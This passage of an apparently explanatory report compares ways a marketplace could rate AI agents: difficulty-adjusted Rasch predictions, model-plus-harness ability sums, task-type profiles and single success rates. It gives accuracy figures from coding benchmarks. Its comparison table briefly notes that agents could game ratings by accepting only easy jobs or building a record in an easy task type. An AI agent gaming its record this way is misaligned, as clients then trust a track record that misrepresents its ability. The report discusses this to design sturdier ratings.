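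Predictions were weaker for a benchmark that the model had never seen. Predictions using features from the language models' ratings scored 69.6% on SWE-bench Pro and 74.3% on GSO, compared with 57.1% and 63.7% for a method that used only each model's past success rate. Predictions using results on the tasks themselves would have scored about 91% on both.

Because the Rasch model has no interactions between agent and job, these predictions help a client decide whether to give a job to an agent at all, but not which agent to choose. Adjusting for difficulty still makes records comparable when agents have done different jobs. For example, it would rank agent Z above X if Z is better at both types of job but gets mostly hard ones.

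### Splitting ability between model and harness

Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a harness part, which greatly reduces the data needed. With 20 models and 10 harnesses, there are 200 possible agents but only 30 parts to estimate, and these estimates can predict the success of a pairing that nobody has tried. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, predictions for withheld pairings ranked a successful run above a failed one 92.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for predictions from each task's average success rate and 93.5% for a statistical model fitted to all the results.

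The sum is also a useful starting point for testing a new agent. For 30 withheld pairings on SWE-bench Verified, it was off by an average of 0.79 log-odds before the agent had attempted any tasks. That error is large enough to put an agent with a 50% chance of success at 69%, but a tester without the sum needed results from about 10 randomly chosen tasks to estimate as accurately. By about 40 tasks, the agent had enough results of its own that the starting point made no difference.

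The main check on the split between model and harness ability is a correlation of 0.974 between models' abilities in one shared harness and their abilities across all harnesses. The check covers 38 models in 112 model-harness combinations, about a third of which use the shared harness. In the combined data from all four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 harnesses appear only once, so the ability estimates for those 46 are unreliable.

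A sum can't represent a good match between one model and one harness, because a harness that is half a unit better than another for one model has to be half a unit better for every model. The success rates of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4 show the problem. The predictions in the table use the averages of the four log-odds and treat all tasks as equally hard.

| Agent | Measured success | Prediction from the sum |
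|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands | 57% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 in PI | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands | 49% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra in PI | 60% | 51% |

Astra in OpenHands should be the best of the four agents according to the sum, but it came third, and Astra in PI came first. With only 63 tasks, some of these errors are due to chance.

Ge and colleagues tried seven other ways of combining the two parts, and none predicted better than the sum. One allowed some models to be more sensitive than others to harness quality, but it still ranked the same harness best for every model. A marketplace could start from the sum and add an interaction term for each pairing of model and harness, using partial pooling to pull the terms towards zero. A pairing with few results would then get roughly the sum's prediction, while one with hundreds of results could depart from it.

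### Comparing the formats

A marketplace can also keep a single number and publish the conditions under which it was measured. X's entry might read "80% of 500 jobs: 400 of type A, 100 of type B, 60 clients, one harness". This doesn't make the number more accurate, but a client with a type B job can see that most of the evidence comes from type A jobs. The marketplace needs no extra ratings, only a log of what each job was.

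| Format | Accuracy for a new job | Data needed | Ease of reading | Room for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Good if the mix of jobs stays the same | Success and failure counts | Very easy | Agents can accept only easy jobs |
| One number with its conditions | The same, but clients can see when it may not apply | Counts and a log of conditions | Easy | Choosing easy jobs becomes visible if the log is honest |
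| Profile by task type | Better where types differ and the agent has enough jobs | Jobs in each cell, or pooling across cells | Harder as cells multiply | With pooling, agents can build a record in an easy type |
| Predictive model | Better on new coding tasks, less so on unfamiliar benchmarks | Results for many agents on shared tasks, and a description of each task | One forecast per job, but hard to check | Clients working with an agent can describe easy jobs as hard |

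Only some of these comparisons rest on data from language-model agents. The advantage of a predictive model over a single number has the strongest support, though only for coding. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that, for ranking models across different kinds of work, a statistical model agreed better with outside benchmarks than a plain average did. The evidence for profiles by task type is weaker. Xia and Wang measured the gain on the same AppWorld runs that they used to choose the agents, and they showed the benefit of pooling only in simulation. Their attack used real agents' results but a hypothetical attacker.

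The case for publishing conditions and the ratings for ease of reading are based only on argument. Clients might ignore a list of conditions or trust a precise-looking forecast too much. The accuracy of the four formats would be easier to test. A marketplace could compute each format from the first half of its records, use it to forecast each job in the second half, and count how often it would have led a client to the agent that did better.
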